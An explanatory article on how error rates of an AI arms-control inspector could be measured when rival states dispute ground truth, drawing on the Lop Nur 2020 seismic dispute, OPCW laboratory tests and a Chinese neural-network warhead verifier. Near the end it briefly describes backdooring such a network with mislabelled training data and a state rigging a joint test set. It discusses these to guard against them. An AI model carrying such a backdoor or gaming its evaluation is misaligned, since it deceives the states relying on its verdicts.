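# Measuring the errors of an arms-control AI inspector when rivals dispute the truth

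## What is an AI inspector, and why can its verdicts not simply be marked right or wrong?

An AI inspector is an artificial-intelligence system that judges from evidence whether a state is complying with an arms-control agreement. The evidence may be satellite images, seismic recordings, radiation readings or written records, and the verdict may be as simple as "compliant" or "violation". This work, which diplomats call verification, is much older than the software. Harack, Trager and colleagues define it in *Verification for International AI Governance* as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance.

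The inspecting side is the state that relies on a verdict, and the inspected side is the state it is about. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state is both, so each needs to know how often the inspector reports cheating where there was none and how often it clears a state that cheated. Engineers normally measure these error rates by running a system on cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. Rival states can't easily do that, because they seldom agree on which past cases were violations. They can stage their own cases, study declared weapons, or invite each other to try to fool the inspector, and each method gives part of the answer.

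Human inspectors have had less work recently. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, relied on inspectors' visits to confirm what each side declared. Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Donald Trump had rejected Vladimir Putin's proposal to extend the limits and called for a new treaty instead, according to Dawn's *US urges new ‘three-way nuclear deal’ with Russia and China* (2026).

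The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes replacing on-site visits with "cooperative technical means". Satellites would make most of the observations, and the inspected side would help by opening its silo doors as a satellite passed over, or by displaying its missiles' re-entry vehicles (the cones that carry the warheads). AI would help to find, classify and count nuclear bombers in optical and radar images. The Federation acknowledges that a satellite can count the cones but cannot tell a warhead from a decoy, so the count gives only an upper limit on the number of warheads.

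All this is still a proposal. Nobody has publicly reported an AI inspector that two rivals built together and now use, and a Chinese system designed to tell real warheads from decoys is a research project. Most of the evidence about how an AI inspector would perform comes from nuclear and chemical verification by people and instruments, so applying those conclusions to AI is an inference.

### Two errors and a base rate

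A verdict can be wrong in two ways.

| | The state complied | The state violated |
|---|---|---|
| **The inspector reports a violation** | False positive (false alarm) | Correct alarm |
| **The inspector reports compliance** | Correct clearance | False negative (miss) |

The false-positive rate is the share of compliant cases that the inspector calls violations. The false-negative rate is the share of violations that it calls compliant, and the detection rate is one minus the false-negative rate. Each rate uses the cases in one column of the table, so someone must first decide which cases are compliant and which are violations, and rivals get stuck on that step.

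Most such systems produce a suspicion score, and their operators choose the threshold at which the inspector reports a violation. Lowering the threshold catches more cheating but raises more false alarms. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which rivals will judge differently.

How often an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all inspected cases that really are violations. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites, of which 5 are in violation, and the inspector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, it will raise 4.5 alarms at the violating sites and about 50 at the 995 compliant ones. A government that protested at every alarm would therefore be wrong about 92% of the time.

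The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, is:

share of alarms that are right = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For even half of its alarms to be right at the same detection rate, this inspector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.45%, one-eleventh of its current rate. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the inspector gives the correct verdict on about 95% of the sites, while calling every site compliant would be correct for 99.5%.

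Rivals also disagree about the base rate. If the inspecting side believes that 50 of the 1,000 sites are cheating, it will calculate that nearly half of the alarms are right (45 out of about 93). The inspected side maintains that no site is cheating, so it considers every alarm false. The two governments could therefore accept the same error rates and still disagree about how likely an alarm is to be right.

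### Why nobody holds an agreed answer key

Sorting cases into the columns requires ground truth, the facts against which someone can mark a verdict right or wrong. A hospital testing an AI on tumour scans can get those facts by waiting for the biopsies, but arms control rarely has a comparable check.

One reason is that violations are rare and the states that commit them hide them. Few are confirmed, and those few are probably unrepresentative, since clumsy cheats are easier to catch. Evidence that could confirm the others often comes from satellites, intercepted messages or agents that a government does not want to expose. The inspected side has secrets to protect too. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which states believe the openness needed to prove compliance would also make them less safe.

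Two governments can also agree on every physical fact and still disagree about whether the treaty's wording forbids what was done. An accused state has reason to deny the charge whether it is guilty or innocent, so an outsider can learn very little from the denial.

People use the word "truth" here for several things that can differ. The physical truth is whether a device in a tunnel produced a nuclear chain reaction on a given afternoon, regardless of whether anyone can find out. The state that dug the tunnel surely knows this privately, and a rival with a good source might too. What both governments accept as true can lag behind the physical truth by decades or never match it.

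Calculating an error rate in the engineer's sense requires knowing the physical truth. A government can calculate one from what it privately knows, but its rival then has to take the number on trust. Both will accept an error rate only if it comes from cases whose answers they agree on.

### The event of 22 June 2020

At 9:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, a seismic station at Makanchi, in eastern Kazakhstan, recorded a faint tremor from the region of Lop Nur, about 450 miles away, where China tested nuclear weapons until 1996. The station is part of the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs to watch for breaches of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it has never entered into force.

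In a speech in Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test that day. His delegation asked the Conference on Disarmament (2026) to circulate the speech as an official document. He said that China was also preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT, and that its military had hidden its explosions by "decoupling" them. Decoupling a test means setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock reaching the surrounding rock.

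*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the US State Department voiced concern about Chinese activities in 2019 but did not conclude that China had broken its obligations, and that DiNanno's speech was the first direct accusation. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, PISM) adds that in 2020 the State Department complained that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

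China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, at first did not directly address the charge, ThePrint reported, and instead accused the United States of hyping a Chinese nuclear threat. Five days later, China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. That suspicion had some basis. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, so both countries had something to gain from their version of events.

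The CTBTO made two statements that are consistent, though they can seem to contradict each other. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Floyd explained that the network can identify explosions consistent with a nuclear test of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, that these events were far below that level, and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. The 6 February verdict was therefore negative, but the network could hardly have produced a positive one for events this small. Its routine detection rate for a ten-tonne explosion is close to zero, so the lack of a detection is almost no evidence that no such explosion took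 place.

Also on 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, laid out the American case at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He said the event had a magnitude of 2.75 and that there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion". Later that month in Geneva, according to a report carried by WTOP, he made a weaker claim, speaking of "a probable explosion". According to Financial News (2026), he argued that American analysts had compared the signal with past explosions and earthquakes, and that it matched a single explosion and did not look like an ordinary mining blast.

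### What the seismologists could and could not tell

An explosion pushes outward in all directions, producing mostly compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along the wave's path. An earthquake is a slip along a fault and usually produces stronger shear waves, which move the ground sideways. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, independently found the 9:18 signal and saw strong compressional waves relative to shear waves, which fits an explosion. But it warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when the observations come from a single good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said that the signal was weak and that a natural event remained possible.

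Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst interviewed for Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), was more doubtful. He thought a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the shaking. In his view, the public information about the signal did not establish that it came from an explosion, let alone a nuclear one, or even that it came from the Chinese test site.

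The comparison with past explosions is also shakier than it sounds. China's ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, as the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) points out. Each whole step of magnitude means ten times the ground motion, so the smallest of those ten shook the ground more than a hundred times as hard as the 2020 event. An analyst who uses them as the model for what a Chinese test looks like is extrapolating a long way down. (The author of the Work Group's article guesses that AI helped to bring the old event back to light. It is only a guess, and US officials have not described how they reached their finding.)

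Nobody has settled what the second signal was. An explosion in a cavity followed by the cavity's collapse would make two jolts close together, and so would a pair of small earthquakes. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion. The fullest later assessment, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from SWP, a foreign-policy institute in Berlin, describes two distinguishable explosions but then explains the second signal as a collapse. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, much too far for a blast and the collapse of its own cavity. This might be strong evidence against the collapse theory if the coordinates were accurate, but they may well not be. NORSAR said it could not pin down the epicentre, and locations for such faint signals can be far off.

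Even the estimated size of the supposed explosion depends on the cavity it was in. SWP reports a State Department estimate of 10 tons of TNT for a device in direct contact with the rock. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies in which decoupling, or detonating a device in a cavity to muffle it, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock and at most 70 in a salt dome. Tunnel-shaped cavities reduced it less, by a factor of 5 to 10 in experiments with chemical explosives. The same seismic signal from Makanchi is therefore compatible with 10, 50 or 700 tons. China's earlier tests at the site were in granite and other rock, which makes the top of that range unlikely.

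SWP multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons, and treats a yield of that size as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear, since permitted experiments are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the larger yield depends on assuming decoupling, and the main reason to assume decoupling is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the estimate is 10 tons, which ordinary explosives can produce.

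### A reanalysis and two satellite images

The nearest thing to an automated inspector in this affair is the work of the seismologist Ivan Kitov. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation* (2026), he uses the recorded waveform of a known event as a template and slides it along the monitoring network's continuous recordings, looking for stretches that match. This method can find signals roughly ten times smaller than standard processing can. Kitov used 76 known events as templates and searched three days, 21 to 23 June, because he was unsure from the news reports which time zone the accusation referred to.

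He also had to choose a threshold. He tuned the detector at each station to allow about one detection a minute, then kept only the candidates for which enough stations pointed to a common source. He had no set of confirmed small explosions at Lop Nur to estimate a detection rate from, so he set the threshold by how many alarms the next stage could handle.

The search produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst had checked any of them, and Kitov did not single out the 9:18 signal. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which he took as a hint that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. The CTBTO's analyst-reviewed bulletin listed only one event in the area that day, at 10:38 UTC with a magnitude of 3.87, which Kitov considered too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test. He left open whether a test took place below the network's threshold, the CTBTO's data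 centre missed it, or nothing happened.

His paper also gives an idea of the base rate. Between 2003 and 2025, the CTBTO's analysts catalogued more than 5,000 seismic events in a wider stretch of the region. An inspector with a false-positive rate of 5% would have raised about 250 false alarms among those events. The catalogue is incomplete below about magnitude 4, so events of magnitude 2.75 are even more numerous and mostly unrecorded. Science News describes an earlier ambiguous case, a disturbance near Lop Nur in March 2003, as an example of what forensic seismologists have to tell apart from a secret test.

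Satellite images did not settle whether China had conducted a test. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March 2020 with images from 25 June, three days after the event, and found no significant activity or change. They did not conclude that this cleared China, because the test could have happened elsewhere on the large site, and even a test in that tunnel area might have left no visible trace. They also searched geological databases and found a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away, at 6:38 p.m. local time. If that is Beijing time, it equals 10:38 UTC, so the earthquake is very probably the event in the CTBTO's bulletin.

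Later images show new tunnels and drilling rigs at Lop Nur. One imagery analyst, Renny Babiarz, told Science that two recently dug shafts are most likely for nuclear tests that release energy. This is evidence about what China may be preparing, but it is weak evidence about what happened on one afternoon in 2020. SWP also notes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites.

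### Who could settle it

The Chinese government knows what happened, or can find out. The China Earthquake Administration runs a dense network of seismometers that outsiders mostly cannot consult, and Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that the network's recordings could settle the question. The US government may also know more than it has made public. A former senior official told CNN that information about the 2020 event had been declassified, but when NPR asked Yeaw whether the United States had anything beyond the seismic readings, he declined to answer. An aircraft might have detected traces of radioactive gas, or US intelligence might have intercepted Chinese scientists' conversations, but US officials have not revealed whether any such evidence exists.

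Inspectors on the ground could use gravity sensors and seismic arrays to look for a cavity, but the treaty allows such visits only once it is in force, and it still needs nine ratifications. PISM (2026) concluded that the dispute is hard to resolve objectively in either government's favour because years have passed since 2020 and no inspection has taken place. It also said that American analysts may have misread a large conventional explosion or a permitted experiment.

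Even if all of that evidence came out, it would not settle what the treaty forbids. Liang writes that the negotiating parties all understood it to ban any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, one that grows by itself. Rodgers and Bermudez write that the treaty has no agreed definition of a nuclear test because the line is so hard to draw technically. Both can be right, since a shared understanding among negotiators is weaker than a definition in the text. The difference matters most for very small experiments, just above or below the point where a chain reaction sustains itself. Safety tests, which check that a warhead will not go off by accident, can fall in that range. Panda, of the Carnegie Endowment, mentioned such tests to Michigan Public (2026) as a benign explanation for the larger yields that China is allegedly planning.

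The position had changed little by the autumn. In August 2026 SWP still judged the seismic evidence inconclusive, but it criticized Beijing for offering no convincing explanation. On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in an underground tunnel. The Energy Department said the aim was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the blast imitated a decoupled test of the kind that Washington accuses China of conducting.

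### Marking an AI on the Lop Nur event

Two AI inspectors given the Makanchi recording might disagree, one reporting a violation and the other compliance. American officials would mark the violation verdict correct, Chinese officials would mark it a false alarm, and NORSAR, by its own account, would have no basis for marking either. An inspector that returned "60% likely to be an explosion" would be no easier to grade, because a single event cannot show whether 60% was the right number. Even proof of an explosion would not establish a violation, because the treaty permits chemical explosions.

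A single disputed case can change the detection rate substantially, because there are so few violations to count. Suppose an inspector caught all four of the violations that both sides accept and cleared China over Lop Nur. Its detection rate is 100% if the event was innocent and 80% if it was a test. The false-positive rate hardly moves, because one more false alarm among a thousand compliant cases adds a tenth of a percentage point. Disputes over labels therefore do most harm to the detection rate, which is what a state afraid of cheating cares about.

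The two governments could agree to leave such cases out. The test would then contain only events clear enough for rivals to agree on, and the inspector's score on those would be little evidence of its accuracy on the faint, muffled and deniable events that are the reason to have an inspector.

Either government could also mark the AI's verdicts in private. If the United States holds secret evidence, it can score an AI against that evidence and learn something about its accuracy, but it can't show China how it reached the score. Almost everyone would believe China if it admitted that the event was a test, but a statement that it was an earthquake would convince nobody who already doubted it, even if it were true. Chinese seismic recordings might be more convincing, provided outsiders could verify that they were genuine.

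The Americans who set off the explosion of 30 September 2026 know what was in the tunnel, how much of it there was and when it exploded. They can therefore mark any AI's verdict on the recordings right or wrong, but Chinese officials have only the American account to mark it against.

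## Could rivals build a shared set of test cases?

Chinese officials would have less reason to doubt the American account of the tunnel explosion if they had helped pack the tunnel. Two states could likewise prepare an AI inspector's test cases together. They would know the right answer to each case because they had built it in, and everyone involved would know that a test was under way.

No two rivals have publicly reported building a shared set of test cases for an AI inspector. Chemists have come much closer. Laboratories in the United States, Russia, China and Iran all take the same test of whether they can identify traces of chemical weapons.

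Suppose two states agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, and an AI inspector judges from radiation readings whether each object they hand over is real. Handing over a fake is the violation. The two states could build a test like this:

1. They agree on what counts as a fake. If someone has removed a third of a warhead's uranium, for example, is it still a warhead?
2. Each side contributes cases of both kinds, genuine objects and fakes.
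3. The makers fix each right answer by construction. They weigh and record what goes into an object while the other side watches, and then both sides seal it.
4. Each side checks the other's cases and objects to any label it doubts. It has to do this before the inspector judges them, or it will be tempted to object only to the embarrassing ones.
5. A random draw selects the final set. Each side writes down a secret number, they reveal the numbers together, and the sum determines the draw, so neither side can steer it.
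6. The developers do not see the selected cases before the test, and the two sides keep some back for testing later versions.
7. Both sides run the inspector together and count misses and false alarms separately.

Half of the test cases can be fakes even if real cheating is very rare, because neither error rate depends on the base rate.

### Yellow rain and the missing test

An old dispute illustrates what can happen when nobody has checked the testers' accuracy. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with toxins for use as weapons. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) recounts that refugees had described an oily yellow liquid falling from aircraft, followed by vomiting, bleeding and death.

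The physical evidence came from chemists at the University of Minnesota, who found trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce, in samples from the alleged attacks. *Analysis for Fusarium toxins in various samples implicated in biological warfare* (Mirocha, Pawlosky and colleagues, 1983) reported concentrations of up to 143 parts per million. But the US Army's chemical laboratory found no trichothecenes in more than 80 samples, or in its portion of the sample that had given the Minnesota chemists their highest reading.

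The Army's method may have been unable to recover the toxin from a real leaf, or the Minnesota sample may have been contaminated. If both laboratories had analysed the same prepared leaves, some with a known dose of toxin and some without, the results would have helped to decide between these explanations. The US government did send the university chemists some harmless control samples, and the chemists' defenders pointed out that they never reported a false positive in them. That counts in the chemists' favour, but Moscow did not help prepare the controls, and the strength of this evidence depends on how many there were.

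The yellow material turned out to be mostly pollen. Meselson and Robinson (2008) report in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that a British government scientist noticed this under a microscope in January 1982, and that at least 100 samples gave the same result. US officials answered that the Soviets had added the pollen to keep the toxins in people's lungs. Researchers then watched wild honeybees in Thailand release showers of yellow faeces that looked just like the samples. Meselson and Robinson blame the original finding on unreliable laboratory methods and a lack of independent review. As of 2001, according to Tucker, the United States had not retracted the charge.

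Shared test cases could have shown how often each laboratory found toxins that weren't there. They would not have settled the whole dispute, because a laboratory that correctly finds a toxin on a leaf still can't tell whether an aircraft put it there.

### How chemical laboratories take a joint test

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its members set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to enforce it and adopted a common test for laboratories the same year. One laboratory prepares samples by adding ("spiking") a few chemicals, and another helps evaluate the answers. The OPCW (2025) seeks volunteers for both jobs from laboratories it has already approved. Each of the other laboratories taking the test receives the samples and must work out what they contain. The samples have also contained substances added only to complicate the analysis, according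 to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that takes the test.

Under the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), a laboratory has 15 days to complete the test and must support each identification with at least two analytical techniques. It gains a point for each chemical it identifies correctly, loses one for each it misses, and fails the test if it reports a single false positive.

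The grading penalises a false detection much more heavily than a missed chemical. In the round that ended in August 2025, the OPCW (2025) gave an F to an Algerian laboratory that correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but also reported one that wasn't there. A Malaysian laboratory that received credit for only one of the seven got a D.

Correct guesses also earn no credit. In the round that ended in March 2026, a Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but received credit for none because it had not supplied enough data to support its identifications. An AI inspector that returned only "violation" or "compliant" would fail under this rule even if all its answers were right.

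That round is also the best evidence that rivals can share a test. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the results. Of the 25 scored laboratories, 12 earned an A, including two from China, two from Russia, one from Iran and one from the United States (OPCW, 2026). All participants had two weeks to comment and say whether they accepted their grades. To keep its approval, a laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests (OPCW, 2026).

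It is less clear whether rivals would accept each other as examiners. A US Army laboratory evaluated the August 2025 round, and no Russian, Chinese or Iranian laboratory took part. Their absence may be a coincidence, since approved laboratories normally have to take only one test a year, and no British or Swedish laboratory took part either.

The two rounds probably also differed in difficulty. The eleven laboratories scored in both rounds earned credit for a combined 44 of 77 chemicals in August and 58 of 77 in March, and none did worse the second time. They may have improved, but more likely the August samples were harder, since at least 11 of the 16 laboratories that handed in a report missed the same chemical. An error rate depends on the test cases as well as on the inspector, so an agreement to accept "a miss rate below 5%" means very little unless the rivals also agree on how hard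 the cases should be.

The OPCW's test has other gaps that an AI test could share. It produces no false-positive rate, because the number of chemicals a laboratory could wrongly name is almost unlimited, which leaves no usable total to divide the false positives by. The test was also once less realistic than an inspection. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* noted that each test set contained one sample and one blank, labelled as such, whereas a real inspection would send three unlabelled containers. The test for toxins, the subject of the yellow rain dispute, is still at the trial stage. The OPCW (2026) reported in March on only its second trial, which used ricin.

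Most importantly, the laboratories identify chemicals but do not judge whether anyone violated the treaty. One of the seven chemicals in March was triethanolamine, which is also used in cosmetics. When the members adopted the scoring criteria, they stated that the criteria did not interpret the treaty. They could agree on the test partly because it left out the question of violations, which governments dispute. An AI inspector that reports "enough uranium for a warhead" would be easier to test jointly than one that reports "violation".

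### Simulations, mock objects and real weapons

Two states building test cases for a warhead inspector could simulate warheads on a computer, build mock objects or use real weapons.

| Kind of case | Realism | Is the right answer certain? | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Depends on the computer model | Yes, but only for the simulated object | Few with a public design, many with a real one |
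| Mock object | Real readings from a stand-in | Yes, if both sides watch someone build it | Few |
| Real weapon | Highest | Often only on the owner's word | The weapon's design |

Real weapons are the most realistic test cases, but their labels are the least certain. The inspecting side can't open a warhead to confirm that it is genuine, because the owner won't let it learn the design. American officials ran into this problem in the 1960s in a test programme called Cloudgap. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, they concluded that verifying dismantlement securely, whether by eye or with radiation detectors, was difficult and might be impossible.

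Mock objects avoid most of this and can also expose problems that nobody thought to simulate. In March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research staged a mock inspection at a former military base in Menzingen, Switzerland. A Swiss laboratory hid radioactive sources in containers in two bunkers and left the containers in two others empty. The inspectors had to determine which bunkers held the sources without opening the containers.

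*Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) reports no trouble detecting the sources. In one bunker, 800 grams of depleted uranium, standing in for 11 to 12 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, gave 1,744 counts on the detector. The alarm threshold was just over 52.

At one of the two empty containers, the neutron detector registered 45 counts, above the threshold of 28, so the inspectors reported an anomaly. The team later concluded that neutrons had leaked through from the source in the next bunker. The inspectors had set the threshold four standard deviations above a background reading, a level that chance alone should exceed less than once in a thousand measurements. But they had taken the background reading outdoors, so it did not include the leak. The other empty container also came close to causing a false alarm, with 130 counts above background against a limit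 of 146, probably because the inspectors had pointed the detector in a different direction to measure the background.

One false alarm in two empty bunkers is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%, so Menzingen is almost no help in estimating how often such inspections go wrong. It is much better evidence of why they go wrong. Lepowsky and colleagues also point out that a host could cause a miss by hiding a radiation source nearby during the background measurement, which would raise the threshold and let a real weapon pass.

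Menzingen also shows a weakness in setting a test case's correct answer by how the case is built. The container was empty, as the organisers intended, but the bunker was not free of neutrons. The OPCW had a similar problem in a round in 2000, when a chemical the preparers had added was no longer in the sample. The OPCW (2000) gave an A to two laboratories that found the chemical's breakdown product instead. The people who build a test case therefore have to measure it again just before the test.

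### China's AI warhead inspector

The closest thing to an AI inspector of this kind comes from the China Institute of Atomic Energy. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that judges whether an object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a warhead. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* overstates how new the network is, since *Study on Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technology Based on Physical Encryption* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already applied a simpler machine-learning method to the same problem.

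The network is meant to remove the need for a template, a trusted warhead with which each object is compared. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) had earlier proposed making this comparison in a way that would reveal only whether the two matched. Lyu and colleagues object that the inspecting side cannot be sure the template is a real warhead, and that the method works only for warheads of the same design. They instead use a network trained on simulated examples to recognize the readings from a warhead.

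A neutron source stands 30 centimetres from the object. Its neutrons can split uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, but have too little energy to split much of the more common uranium-238. The splitting atoms release faster neutrons, which pass through a polyethylene wall to a grid of 1,024 detectors. The detectors work without electronics, which makes it harder to hide a spying device in them.

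The wall, which is 10 centimetres thick and has 400 holes, protects the weapon's design. The inspected side plugs 60% of the holes with plastic rods in a secret random pattern. Without the wall, the grid would show a blurred image of a sphere, which could help an inspector infer the weapon's shape. The rods deflect the neutrons and scramble the image, but an object with less uranium-235 still produces visibly fewer counts.

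All the readings are simulated. Lyu and colleagues started from a public model of a warhead containing 12 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium and made fakes by reducing the enrichment to 49% or taking out 4 kilograms of uranium. They then calculated what the detectors would record with different rod patterns and trained the network to tell the fakes from the original. These fakes are fairly crude, since a state trying to cheat might remove much less uranium or add another neutron source to restore the count.

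The scheme also relies on repeated random rounds, which the paper explains with a ring-shaped tunnel that has a locked door halfway round. Someone who claims to know the password walks in by either branch, then a doubter outside calls out which branch to return by. A bluffer will have entered by that branch half the time, so the chance of passing 16 rounds is 1 in 65,536. In a warhead inspection, the inspecting side picks a numbered set of rods and detectors at random, the inspected side arranges the rods in a new secret pattern, and the network evaluates the result.

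This figure does not apply to the network's mistakes. The bluffer takes a new gamble in each round, but a network that mistakes a particular fake for a warhead under one rod pattern may well do so under nearly all of them. Sixteen rounds would then be barely more likely to catch the fake than one round. Random selection protects better against tampering. If the inspected side has rigged half of the detector sets, the inspecting side is likely to pick at least one rigged set in 16 random picks.

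The two sides would also have to agree on what the network should count as a warhead before they labelled any test cases. Lyu and colleagues tested it on loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's, and they wanted it to label these as real. They regard this as proof that the network does not depend on design secrets. But a state could then hand over blocks of uranium, receive credit for dismantling a warhead and keep the warhead. Whether accepting the blocks counts as a miss depends on the treaty.

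### What an outsider could check

Lyu and colleagues give no error rates and do not state how many examples they simulated, so their paper has no figures to support the claims of "millions" of virtual components and extremely high accuracy in a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star. The researchers also tested the network on other warhead designs but withheld those data because the designs are secret.

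An outside physicist could still rebuild the part that uses the public warhead model and see whether a network trained in the same way performs well. If the Chinese institute shared the finished network, foreign scientists could test it on their own simulated fakes, including subtler ones. They could also check the simulation for errors by placing a known amount of uranium behind a real wall and comparing the readings with the simulated ones.

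They could not check whether the secret designs resemble China's actual warheads, or whether someone had slipped a mislabelled example into the training data. If a few fakes with an unusual feature were labelled "real", the network could learn to pass anything with that feature. Ordinary test cases would probably never reveal this. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn of such back doors in systems that rivals build together, but still consider verification one of the more suitable areas for cooperation.

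The Chinese researchers propose that the two sides jointly run the simulations, train the network and seal it, which would make a back door harder to insert. But the inspected side would first have to declare data about its nuclear material, presumably including the mass and enrichment of the uranium, and governments may consider those secret too. As a compromise, the two sides could train and test the network on a wide range of invented designs that neither uses. Both could then inspect every example, but neither would know for certain that the results apply to real warheads.

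### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the inspector catches every fake in the test. Its true miss rate, *p*, could still be above zero, since it may have been lucky. If the cases are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before this chance falls below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

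upper bound on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* for large *n*

The inspector must catch 59 fakes without a miss to show that its miss rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. If it misses one, the test needs 93 and 473 fakes instead.

Smaller tests prove little about error rates. A laboratory that identifies all seven chemicals in an OPCW round could still have a miss rate of up to 35%. With three perfect rounds of seven, the bound falls to 13%. A laboratory that passes several of these hard tests is probably very good, but its scores alone don't establish a low error rate.

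The same formula applies to false alarms, with genuine objects in place of fakes. In the earlier example of a 1,000-site treaty, the false-positive rate had to be about 0.45% for even half the alarms to be right. Proving that would take around 660 compliant cases with no false alarms. A state could easily simulate that many, but building 660 mock warheads would be extremely expensive.

Some good inspectors will also fail a strict pass mark. An inspector with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of catching 59 out of 59 fakes. The two sides therefore have to agree on the number of cases and the pass mark before the test, or whichever side dislikes the result can ask for another round.

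All of this assumes that the cases are independent, and near-copies are not. Suppose the 299 fakes consist of 13 designs, each simulated with 23 different rod patterns. If the network either recognises a design under every pattern or misses it under every pattern, the test has only 13 independent cases. The upper bound on the miss rate is then 21%, not the 1% that the formula gives for 299 cases.

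Real cases usually fall in between. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of copies of each design and *r* measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With *r* at 0.5, the 299 fakes count as about 25 independent ones, and the bound is 11%. The OPCW's August 2025 round included the same chemical, thiodiglycol, twice. At least four laboratories earned credit for one and not the other, so the repeat added some information, but less than a new chemical would have. "Millions" of simulated components could count as only a few dozen independent cases if they came from a few dozen designs.

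### Could a side rig the set?

The main objection to a joint test is that a state can prepare for it. The state can train the inspector on its own cases until the inspector passes them all, or leave out the kind of cheating it is planning.

The two sides can largely prevent the first trick by scoring each side's cases separately. Suppose the inspector catches all of one state's fakes but misses 20% of its rival's. If the test set is drawn equally from both, the overall miss rate of 10% hides this difference, but separate scores show it. Drawing cases at random helps less here, because a state that has trained the inspector on its whole contribution benefits whichever of its cases are drawn. The random draw mainly stops a state from choosing a few easy cases for the final test.

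*A review of spiking chemicals* (Norman and Johnson, 2017) lists the chemicals from the first 40 OPCW tests and notes which ones appeared more than once, so chemists could also prepare by practising on those. But practising on thiodiglycol, a breakdown product of mustard gas, also prepares a laboratory for a real investigation. Training for the test does little harm when the test covers most of what an inspector will encounter in the field.

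Leaving a method out is harder to prevent. If 10 of the 1,000 fakes in the pool use a certain method, a random draw of 100 has about a 35% chance of including none of them, and a draw of 300 reduces this to about 3%. If no fake in the pool uses the method, drawing more cases does not help. An upper bound of 1% on the miss rate then applies only to the fakes in the pool, and the inspector could miss every fake made with the missing method.

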